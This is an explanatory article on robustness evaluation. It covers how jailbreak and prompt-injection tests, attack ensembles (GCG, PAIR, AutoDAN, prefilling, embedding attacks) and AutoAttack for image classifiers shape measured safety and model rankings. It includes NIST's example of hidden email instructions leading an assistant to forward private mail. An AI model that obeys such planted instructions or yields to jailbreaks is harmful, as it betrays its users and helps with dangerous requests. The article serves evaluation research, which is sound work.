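# Robustness tests with simulated attackers: how the choice of attacks shapes measured safety

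## What does it mean to test a model against a simulated attacker?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, for example for help with malware or a chemical weapon. A red team tries to get that help anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks.

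Much current testing combines red teaming with benchmarking. Researchers choose a set of attack methods, run the same set against several models, and report how often each model fails as a percentage. When they treat the whole set as one simulated attacker, it is called an attack ensemble. This practice comes from research on image classifiers. The percentages depend on which attacks the researchers chose as well as on the models.

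### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it comply with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that reads a message containing hidden instructions and forwards the user's private mail to the message's sender. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from the direct kind, in which the user types the overriding instructions.

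Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, which defeat the intentions of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which defeat those of its user. Somebody has to read the model's answer after an attempted jailbreak to judge whether it is harmful, but a tester can often check the result of an attempted injection just by seeing whether, for example, an email was sent or a file was deleted.

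### One test from start to finish

A jailbreak test begins with a list of harmful goals. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 of them for *HarmBench*, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. They summarized the usage policies of four AI companies and used the summary to write requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or altered goals that many people might pursue for innocent reasons, because a model that helps with those has not obviously failed.

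Next, an attack method turns each goal into one or more prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as a transformation τ that maps a base prompt P to a new prompt τ(P). The transformation may rewrite the request, surround it with other text, or leave it unchanged. The unchanged prompt gives a baseline for how often the model complies when somebody simply asks.

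The testers then send the prompts to the target model and store its responses. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30% under the word-matching rules of earlier papers, so they fixed it at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also had each model always pick the most likely next token, so that the same prompt always produces the same response. Ordinary chatbots choose with some randomness, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a model that looks robust when tested without randomness may still produce harmful text some of the time in real use.

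A judge then decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model; Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model for the job. Under their standard, an attack succeeds if the target model carried out the goal or clearly tried to. Malicious code with a bug still counts, so that a model isn't rated safe just because it is incompetent. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK* that the judge should compare the response with the original goal, never with the rewritten prompt, since the rewriting may have disguised that goal.

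What remains is arithmetic. For a goal *y*, an attack method *g* that produces *N* prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and a model *f*, Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where the judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the goals gives the figure in the table. With 200 goals, one prompt for each and 30 successes, the ASR is 15%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name misleads, because what most papers report is the share of *goals* that the attacker reached, whatever number of attacks that took. With one prompt per goal there is no difference, but once the attacker may try repeatedly, the rule for combining the attempts has a large effect on the number.

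The measured success rate also has sampling error. Beyer and colleagues note that the usual goal sets contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 goals out of 150, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A ten-point gap between two models in a test of that size could be due to chance.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Of these, testers state access most often. A white-box attacker can see inside the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues split black-box access further, since some services reveal the probability the model assigned to each possible token and others return only the finished text. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test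 a system against the worst case. White-box attacks also matter for closed models, because an attack prepared on a model with public weights sometimes works on one whose weights are secret.

Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes with the target's behaviour or with knowledge of its defences. Whether an attack is adaptive is separate from how much access the attacker has to the model. Someone who reads a chatbot's refusal and rephrases the request is making an adaptive attack with only black-box access. A file of prompts computed last year from a model's weights is a static attack, even though making it required white-box access.

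Whether the attacks adapt can decide the result. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful goals and four families of automated attack. Both models withstood static disguises of the request almost completely, and adaptive attacks that worked in repeated steps accounted for most of the remaining weakness. Testing with only the static disguises would have made both models look nearly unbreakable.

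### Four families of attack

Xu and colleagues sort more than thirty published attack methods into seven types, while *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses three. The most useful way to sort attacks when interpreting a robustness score is by what an attacker needs to carry them out.

| Family | Access to the target | Adapts to the target? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Inputs and outputs | No | A collection of known templates |
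| Attacker model | Inputs and outputs | Usually | A second language model, often a judge too |
| Gradient search | Weights of the target or of a substitute | Yes, to the model it searches on | Heavy computation |
| Human testers | Usually inputs and outputs | Yes | Skill, time and wages |

Fixed templates put the attacker's goal into a ready-made frame, such as a fictional role or an unusual format. Anybody can use them with almost no resources. Xu and colleagues observe that methods relying on human-designed patterns tend to produce repetitive prompts, which are easier to detect.

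An attacker model is a second language model that rewrites the request, reads the target's response and tries again. Some versions spread the attempt over several turns of a conversation. PAIR, a well-known method of this kind, needs up to 60 responses per goal from each of the attacker, the target and the judge, according to Beyer and colleagues.

Gradient search uses the gradient, which measures how small changes to the input would change the model's output, to look for text that makes the model more likely to comply. By Beyer and colleagues' count, the best-known method, GCG, runs the model 256,000 times per prompt at its default settings. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce a single test case against a small model.

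Human testing is harder to describe as a method because what testers do depends on who they are. Nasr and colleagues consider human testers the most effective source of attacks fitted to a particular target, but they also say that large-scale human testing is expensive and that testers vary in skill.

No family of attacks makes the others redundant. When Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack.

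### Why the evidence is one-sided

If the judge was right, a successful attack shows that the model can produce the harmful response, whatever we assume about attackers. A failed attack may mean that the model is robust, or only that the attack was weak. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper on attacks that paraphrase text, therefore recommends that researchers report failed attacks together with the search they came from, and not treat them as evidence of robustness against a stronger adversary.

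Evaluators can at least check whether an attack was too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposed a check for image classifiers in which the same attack is run on a version of the defence deliberately built to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real defence is little evidence of robustness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls for the same check in language-model testing, using the medical term "positive control", and finds that laboratories almost never report the result of one.

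Kaur also calculates how high a model's true rate of harmful responses could be when a test finds none. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used set AdvBench, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would give no harmful responses on such a test 59% of the time.

A test that finds no harmful responses is stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Zero harmful responses in 520 shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, while a single harmful response would shift them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.54. Kaur concludes that above a certain harm rate, finding no harmful responses is stronger evidence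 than finding one. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is slightly odd at a rate of 1%, which predicts about five harmful responses, so finding only one would also be evidence for the lower rate.

All of these figures assume roughly independent prompts, and they describe the harm rate only under the attack in use. Testing more prompts of the same kind cannot show how the model would fare against a better attack. An attack's failure is evidence of safety only if the attack is more likely to break unsafe models than safe ones. In Kaur's invented example, an attack campaign has a 0.9 probability of breaking an unsafe model and a 0.1 probability of breaking an acceptable one, so its failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If both probabilities were 0.9, its failure would leave the odds unchanged, despite the high success rate. Testers rarely know either probability,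 and NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do.

### Finding flaws, stating a level, ranking models

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. It hardly matters if the aim is to find flaws, because one confirmed breach gives the developer something to fix, even without a percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues call this approach red teaming as an "existence proof."

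To measure a model's level of safety, the score has to estimate a quantity beyond the test itself, which statisticians call the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial, where the survival rate among participants matters because of what it implies for future patients. For a jailbreak test, the wider population is the set of harmful goals that matter, attempted under stated conditions on the attacker and judged by a correct standard of success. A test can fail to represent those goals before any attack begins if its prompts are poorly chosen. The same researchers examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from an earlier benchmark and found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

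The remaining use of these tests is to rank models, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. A ranking can be correct even when the scores are not, because a weak set of attacks that halves every model's score leaves the order unchanged. But if the attacks understate some models' vulnerability more than others', the order can change while each score still looks plausible. Rankings also need more data. By Kaur's calculation, 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence, but detecting the difference between 1% and 0.5% four times out of five takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

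In measurement theory, a test is valid to the extent that it measures what it purports to measure, and reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. Human red teaming has trouble with reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds among the things that change the outcome. A fixed list of old templates may rank the models the same way every time and still lack validity, because the ranking may reflect only which developers trained their models on those templates.

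### Measuring how far two rankings agree

To test whether a ranking survives a change of attacks, researchers rank the same models under two ensembles of attacks and compute a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. If the order from most to least robust is A, B, C, D under one ensemble and B, A, C, D under the other, the correlation is positive but below 1, because only A and B have switched places.

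Spearman's rho starts from the distance *d* that each model moves between the rankings. For *n* models without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A and B each move one place and the others stay put, so the squared distances add up to 2, and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of models instead. Four models form six pairs, and the two rankings order five of them the same way and one, A and B, differently. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because the same swap produces a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.67, finding these values in two different papers doesn't necessarily mean that one ranking is more stable than the other.

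Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the table. If C and D had changed places instead, rho and tau would be the same, although that swap would not matter to a buyer looking for the most robust model. The problem is harder to see in longer rankings. Swapping the top two of 33 models leaves rho at 0.9997 and tau at 0.996, so two rankings can agree almost perfectly by either measure and still have different models in first place.

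## Why did a fixed set of attacks become the standard test for image classifiers?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "deer" or "ship". Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make it choose the wrong category. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

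A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so testers search for a change to each picture that makes the model misclassify it, and count the picture as robust if the search fails. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient to change the pixels by a small step, pulls the picture back into the permitted range if it has left it, and repeats.

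### Hidden gradients

PGD works only if the gradient indicates which pixel changes will increase the classifier's error. If a defence rounds every colour value before the classifier receives it, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them with a different search method.

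Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways this happens. Rounding and similar operations destroy the gradient, random changes to the picture or the network make it different on every run, and processing a picture many times can make the gradient too large or too small to use. They then examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Against rounding, for example, the attackers ran the defence normally but calculated the gradient as though a smooth function had replaced the rounding.

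One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples) and measured 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers' own results had included a warning sign, since adversarial examples prepared on a different model had already reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so when the black-box attack does better, the white-box search has probably got stuck. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that such warning signs do not appear in every such case.

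Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Their attack estimates which direction to search by testing small random changes to the image, so it needs no gradient from the model. On CIFAR-10, it cut the accuracy of the PixelDefend defence from 75% to below 10%, while adversarial training stayed close to its original 47%. The original tests had therefore ranked the weaker defence higher. The paper defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its error under the worst permitted changes and its error under the changes the attack finds. Rankings become unreliable when some models have much more obscurity than others.

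### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues advised researchers to attack each defence with methods designed for it. That takes skill and makes results from different papers hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a minimum test that anybody could run.

| Attack | How it searches | Uses gradients? |
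|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | An improved PGD with the usual measure of error, cross-entropy | Yes |
| APGD-DLR | The same search with a different measure of error, aimed at each of nine likely wrong categories | Yes |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the category | Yes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | No |

The second measure of error is there because cross-entropy has a weakness. A classifier gives each category a score and chooses the highest. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves all its decisions unchanged, but it makes the model so confident that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

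$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where *z*ᵧ is the score of the correct category and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the result stays the same.

Ordinary PGD also requires the researcher to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong. The improved version starts with large steps. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error or if progress has stalled. Croce and Hein fixed all the other settings for every model, so researchers testing their own defences have nothing to tune.

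An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the test can still expose a weak model when one attack fails. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against APGD-CE but 0% against APGD-DLR. Combining attacks also helps when several work moderately well but on different images. For another model, the best single attack left 31.19% accuracy, and the four together left 29.35%.

Write *s*ₐ(*x*) = 1 if attack *a* fools the model on picture *x*, and 0 if it fails. For a set of attacks *A* and *n* pictures that the model classifies correctly or incorrectly before any attack (counting the incorrect ones as already fooled), measured robust accuracy is

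$$R_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\prod_{a\in A}\bigl(1-s_a(x)\bigr)$$

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier withstands every attack, so adding an attack can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. The union rule applies the same logic to harmful goals, counting a goal as reached if any attack in the ensemble succeeds. Weakening the ensemble can raise measured robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, which produced scores about half a point higher than the official ones.

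### Did stronger attacks reorder the models?

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

The ranking also changed a lot. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested at the standard limit of 8, the one with the highest published score, 68.7%, fell to 36.45% and 17th place. The runner-up fell to 22nd. Spearman's rho between the published order and the AutoAttack order, calculated from their figures, is only 0.38. Most of the disagreement comes from five models, which all had published scores above 57% and lost at least 23 percentage points. Rho for the other 20 is 0.94. The original papers had each used their own attacks, whereas AutoAttack applies one strong ensemble to every model. The original tests ranked most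 of the models fairly well but badly misplaced a few, mostly near the top.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AutoAttack with a milder test on a large collection of classifiers, most of which had little resistance to strong attacks. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.64. Average robust accuracy was 20% under the milder test and 4% under AutoAttack. Most models scored close to zero under AutoAttack, so small differences in accuracy determined their rank.

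*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. To keep the test reliable, the organisers exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation procedure on each input. They also run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on results from the models' designers.

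The organisers accept that AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. If Square Attack lowers a model's accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. A model with a published accuracy of 52.4% prompted this rule. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced that to 7.40%. When an adaptive attack beats AutoAttack on a listed model, the organisers keep the AutoAttack score, add the lower result in a column for the best known robust accuracy, and rank the model by the lower result.

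In April 2026 RobustBench listed 99 CIFAR-10 entries for the standard limit. A model from the MeanSparse project had the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but an adaptive attack had lowered it to 73.10%, which put the model second. Another model, based on a neural ODE, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% and from fifth place to 16th. In the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, an adaptive attack also cut the highest AutoAttack score, from 44.78% to 42.25%, and put that model second.

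On the full CIFAR-10 list, only 16 entries have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score, and only four of those differ by more than a percentage point. The rankings by the two measures are almost identical, with a Spearman's rho of about 0.999, although they have different top entries. This correlation probably makes AutoAttack look more reliable than it is. Most entries have no separate result from an adaptive attack, so their AutoAttack score is also counted as their best known accuracy.

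### Robustness as a curve

The limit of 8 is a convention, and a model that does well at 8 may do badly at 12. A curve of robust accuracy at every size of change describes the model more fully. Testers draw this curve using minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each picture that fools the model. The curve's height at size ε is the share of pictures for which that smallest change is larger than ε.

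Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used such curves to compare the attacks themselves. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the model per picture. For every picture they took the smallest successful change that any attack had found, and drew a best-known curve from these. An attack's score, which they call optimality, is

$$\xi=\frac{B-A}{B-A^{*}}$$

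where *A* is the area under the attack's own curve, *A*\* is the area under the best-known curve, and *B* is the area there would be if the attack never succeeded. An attack that matches the best-known curve scores 1, and one that always fails scores 0.

No attack reached 1 on average across the models, which is a good argument for using several. More surprisingly, in one CIFAR-10 comparison, the same attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in its designers' code but about 26% in a popular software library. The library's version started from five random points instead of one and used up its allowance before searching properly. Two laboratories can therefore use the same list of attacks and still apply tests of very different strength.

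In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues extended the method from single attacks to ensembles. Their procedure starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack adds the most optimality per pass, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes. They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes, the ensembles came at least as close to the best-known curve as AutoAttack did on 10 to 13 of the 13 test models, depending on how the size of a change was measured. At the standard limit on changes to each colour value, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average.

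Replacing AutoAttack with the new 12,000-pass ensemble, while keeping the permitted size of the change to an image fixed, moves no model more than two places in any of the rankings that can be compared. Varying the permitted size has a much larger effect. When Scionis and colleagues limited the overall (Euclidean) size of the change and ran AutoAttack over a range of limits, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. Some movement is unavoidable, because at a limit of zero the models are ranked by ordinary accuracy. But some pairs of models also swap places when the limit rises slightly above the standard one.

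Rankings also depend on how the size of a change to an image is measured. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first when attacks could change every colour value slightly came 13th when they could change only a few pixels, but drastically. Both ensembles in the comparison consist largely of strong gradient searches, so their close agreement is weak evidence of what an entirely different kind of attack would do. Scionis and colleagues note that their own ensembles cannot fairly test defences that hide their gradients.

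One proposal is to rank models by the area under the whole curve, which removes the need to choose one size of change. But a single area cannot show which of two models is better against small changes and which is better against large ones.

### What language models lack

Image researchers could settle on a standard ensemble of attacks because they had already agreed on what the attacker may do. They limited changes to an image so that a picture of a deer would still show a deer. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to such small changes does not guarantee safety in real use, but the limits give all researchers the same problem. No comparable limit covers the ways an attacker can reword a harmful request, split it over several messages or surround it with other text.

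Success is also easy to check in an image test, because the program compares the model's predicted category with the correct one. A jailbreak test depends on a judge, and judges disagree and make mistakes.

Finally, strong attacks on images take relatively little compute. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so a gradient search can improve an attack gradually. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed at most about 7,600 passes through the model per picture. Text changes one whole token at a time, which makes the gradient a much poorer guide, and GCG runs the model 256,000 times per prompt, more than 30 times as many.

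## What did ranking 33 language models by a six-attack ensemble show?

Strong attacks on language models take so much computing time that few research groups can run several of them on every model. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, looked for a faster test that would rank models in the same order. They ranked 33 models with an ensemble of six attacks and with each of three faster tests, then compared the rankings. The simplest test, which just makes the harmful request, came closest to the ensemble's ranking.

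### The ensemble

| Attack | How it produces prompts | Prompts per goal |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search for a string of text to add to the request | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | A language model trained to write such strings | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | Fixed templates written by people | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Repeated variation and recombination of human-written prompts | 100 |
| BEAST | Builds an added string token by token and keeps the most promising versions | 40 |
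| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the request after reading the response | 25 |

That makes 727 prompts for each goal, or about 7.2 million attempts across 300 goals and 33 models. Researchers who use GCG or BEAST normally send the target only the final prompt of each search, but Beyer and colleagues also sent the intermediate ones, which makes the attacks stronger.

The target model gave one response to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. A response counted as harmful only if two judge models, the HarmBench classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3, both flagged it. Under the union rule, the attacker reached the goal if even one of 727 responses counted as harmful, so a single mistaken verdict could decide the result. Requiring two judges to agree makes that less likely.

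The ensemble took 1,731 seconds (about 29 minutes) per goal on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. That comes to about 144 hours per model and almost 4,800 hours for all 33 models.

### Three cheap substitutes

In a plain request ("direct prompting" in the paper), the attacker sends the harmful goal to the model unchanged and collects one response. This takes about a second per goal, or five minutes for all 300.

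A prefilling attack assumes that the attacker can write the opening words of the model's response. The tester writes an opening in which the model seems to have already agreed to the request, and the model continues from there. The attack also takes about a second. Some companies have let users prefill responses from their hosted models, so the threat is realistic in some settings.

The embedding-space attack needs white-box access. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The attack changes those numbers directly instead of choosing different words. A gradient search works as quickly on embeddings as on pixel values, and takes only about five seconds per goal. Nobody typing into a chatbot could carry out this attack, and the ranking uses it only as a measurement.

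Across six families of models, the ranking by plain requests had a Spearman's rho of 0.94 and a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the ensemble's ranking. A tau of 0.83 means that, leaving ties aside, the two tests disagreed about the order of roughly one pair of models in twelve. Beyer and colleagues report a slightly higher rho of 0.97 in a 2025 workshop version of the paper. The other two substitutes had rhos of 0.90 and 0.79.

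### Ranking models with a test that rarely succeeds

Plain requests succeeded on fewer than 5% of goals for most models, even when the ensemble's success rates on those models differed. The exceptions were models so weak that the ensemble reached nearly every goal. The relationship between the two success rates is therefore not linear. This does not affect a rank correlation, but it lowers the linear (Pearson) correlation, which was only 0.62 among variants of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

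The paper's abstract reports a rho of 0.94 alongside a linear correlation of 0.87, but the two probably come from different tests. The 0.94 is for plain requests, which had a low linear correlation across families, so the 0.87 is presumably for the embedding-space attack. A developer who measures 1% on one model and 2% on another with plain requests can guess which is more robust, but can't work out how often a determined attacker would break either.

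Low success rates also explain why the test needs many goals. A model that complies with 1% of plain requests has a 61% chance of complying with none of 50, which would tie it with every other model that scored zero. With 300 goals, that chance falls to 5%. Beyer and colleagues found that the embedding-space attack ranked models better than plain requests did with fewer than 50 goals, while plain requests were better with 50 or more. They expect to need more goals as models become more robust. Even 300 is far fewer than the thousands of prompts that Kaur calculated are needed to tell two low rates apart.

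Such a test is useful for choosing when to stop safety training. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text, and tested versions with between 1 and 300 training steps. All three substitutes followed the ensemble's success rate fairly well, and plain requests gave the best ranking. A developer could screen dozens of versions this way and save the full ensemble for the last few. I expect this would stop working if the developer also trained the model on the screening requests, because the model could learn to refuse those requests without becoming harder to attack.

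### How much of the correlation comes from the spread of models?

The models ranged from ones that the ensemble broke on almost every goal to ones that researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. This wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

Suppose 33 models fall into three groups of eleven (weak, middling and hardened), and a test separates the groups perfectly but orders the models within each group at random. On average, its ranking would still have a rho of 0.89 and a tau of 0.69 with the true ranking. Plain requests have higher figures, so they probably give some information about models of similar strength. But if they separated three such groups perfectly, an overall tau of 0.83 would mean a tau of only about 0.46 within the groups, or 73% of those pairs ordered correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

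*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in more than 50 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and chat quality. Two benchmarks agreed less on models next to each other in the ranking than on the same number of models chosen at random, and they almost never had the same top three. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) similarly reports that shortened tests agree better with the full test when the models differ more in performance.

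Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models and reporting the correlation both for the whole set and for narrow ranges within it. The comparison of Llama 3 8B variants still covers a wide range, because it includes versions tuned for capability alongside some of the most heavily defended models in the study. Someone choosing between two well-defended models would want to know the correlation among well-defended models alone.

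### Many versions of the same model

The paper's appendix lists 24 published models and 12 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that the researchers trained themselves, a total of 36 rather than 33. Fifteen of the 36 are Llama 3 8B Instruct or models derived directly from it, and another six derive from Mistral 7B. Nearly all of the 36 have fewer than 10 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024.

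Related models make the sample less informative than its size suggests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to measure this effect. They took base models from 25 mixtures of training data, with three separate pretraining runs per mixture, and gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Across prompts, the failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data.

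Which prompts break a model therefore seems to depend mostly on pretraining, and fifteen relatives of Llama 3 8B may share many of the same weak points. They can still differ in how often they break overall. In the same experiment, the order of the safety-training examples accounted for 19% of the variation in the overall rate, and Beyer and colleagues changed the amount of safety training, not just its order. Their versions of Llama 3 8B are useful evidence about the effects of training, but much weaker evidence about whether plain requests would correctly rank an unrelated model.

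### Is the ensemble a good stand-in for real attackers?

Beyer and colleagues present their ensemble as a simulation of real-world red teaming, but they did not compare it with human attackers. A high correlation with the ensemble is useful only to the extent that the ensemble resembles real red teaming.

Some parts of the ensemble are dated. PAIR's attacker model was Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model far weaker than those an attacker could use today. AutoDAN had each target model rewrite the prompts used against it, so the attacker's skill varied by target. AmpleGCG's strings came from a model trained on attacks against Llama 2 7B Chat, which is also in the ranking. A better attacker would probably raise the success rates, but not necessarily by the same amount for every model.

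*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared a similar ensemble with human attackers. That ensemble also combined six automated attacks under a union rule, and it shared GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR with the later study. Experienced red teamers attacked the same 240 goals through a chat window. Up to three people tried each goal, for at most 30 minutes each.

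| Defended version of Llama 3 8B | Ensemble success | Human success |
|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 70.4% |

The ensemble measured the safety of these models very poorly but did better at ranking them. RR, LAT and DERTA are in the same order in both columns. CYGNET fell from first place to second, although its 0% comes from its developers' own tests and is not strictly comparable. Three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so the match is weak support for the ranking.

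The gap between RR and LAT also matters because both models are in the 2025 study. The ensemble's results for the two differed by about four goals out of 240, which could easily be chance, while the human testers' results differed by about 57. Li and colleagues caution against treating automated success rates as a proxy for human ones. Their testers could also use several turns of conversation, while every automated attack had only one, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from human skill.

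### What two agreeing tests imply about a third attacker

Suppose plain requests (P) and the ensemble (E) rank models almost identically, and a new attacker (U) appears. Spearman's rho is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks, so the three correlations must satisfy

$$r_{PE}\,r_{EU}-\sqrt{(1-r_{PE}^2)(1-r_{EU}^2)}\;\le\; r_{PU}\;\le\; r_{PE}\,r_{EU}+\sqrt{(1-r_{PE}^2)(1-r_{EU}^2)}$$

Plain requests and the ensemble have a rho of 0.94, but how well plain requests predict the new attacker's ranking depends on how well the ensemble predicts it. If the ensemble's rho with the new attacker is also 0.94, plain requests must have a rho of at least 0.77 with that attacker. If the ensemble's rho is 0.5, the rho for plain requests could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.77. If the ensemble's rho is unknown, the 0.94 sets no useful limit.

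The agreement justifies replacing this ensemble with plain requests, which take less computation, on models like these. It is also some evidence that the ensemble's ranking does not depend entirely on the details of its six attacks, since plain requests used none of those details and gave nearly the same order. It does not show how far a shared kind of robustness could explain the similar rankings. But both tests used the same goals and the same judges, and each consisted of single-turn requests or attempts to improve them. An attacker using a different method, such as spreading a request over a long conversation, could find weaknesses that neither test covers.

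Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested predictions against an attack that most of the team had never seen. They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had been trained to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Their predictors were attacks that alter a model's weights or internal values, including one on embeddings, and several of these correlated well with ordinary attacks through the input. The correlations weakened when team members from the UK AI Security Institute ran a secret attack, though some held up.

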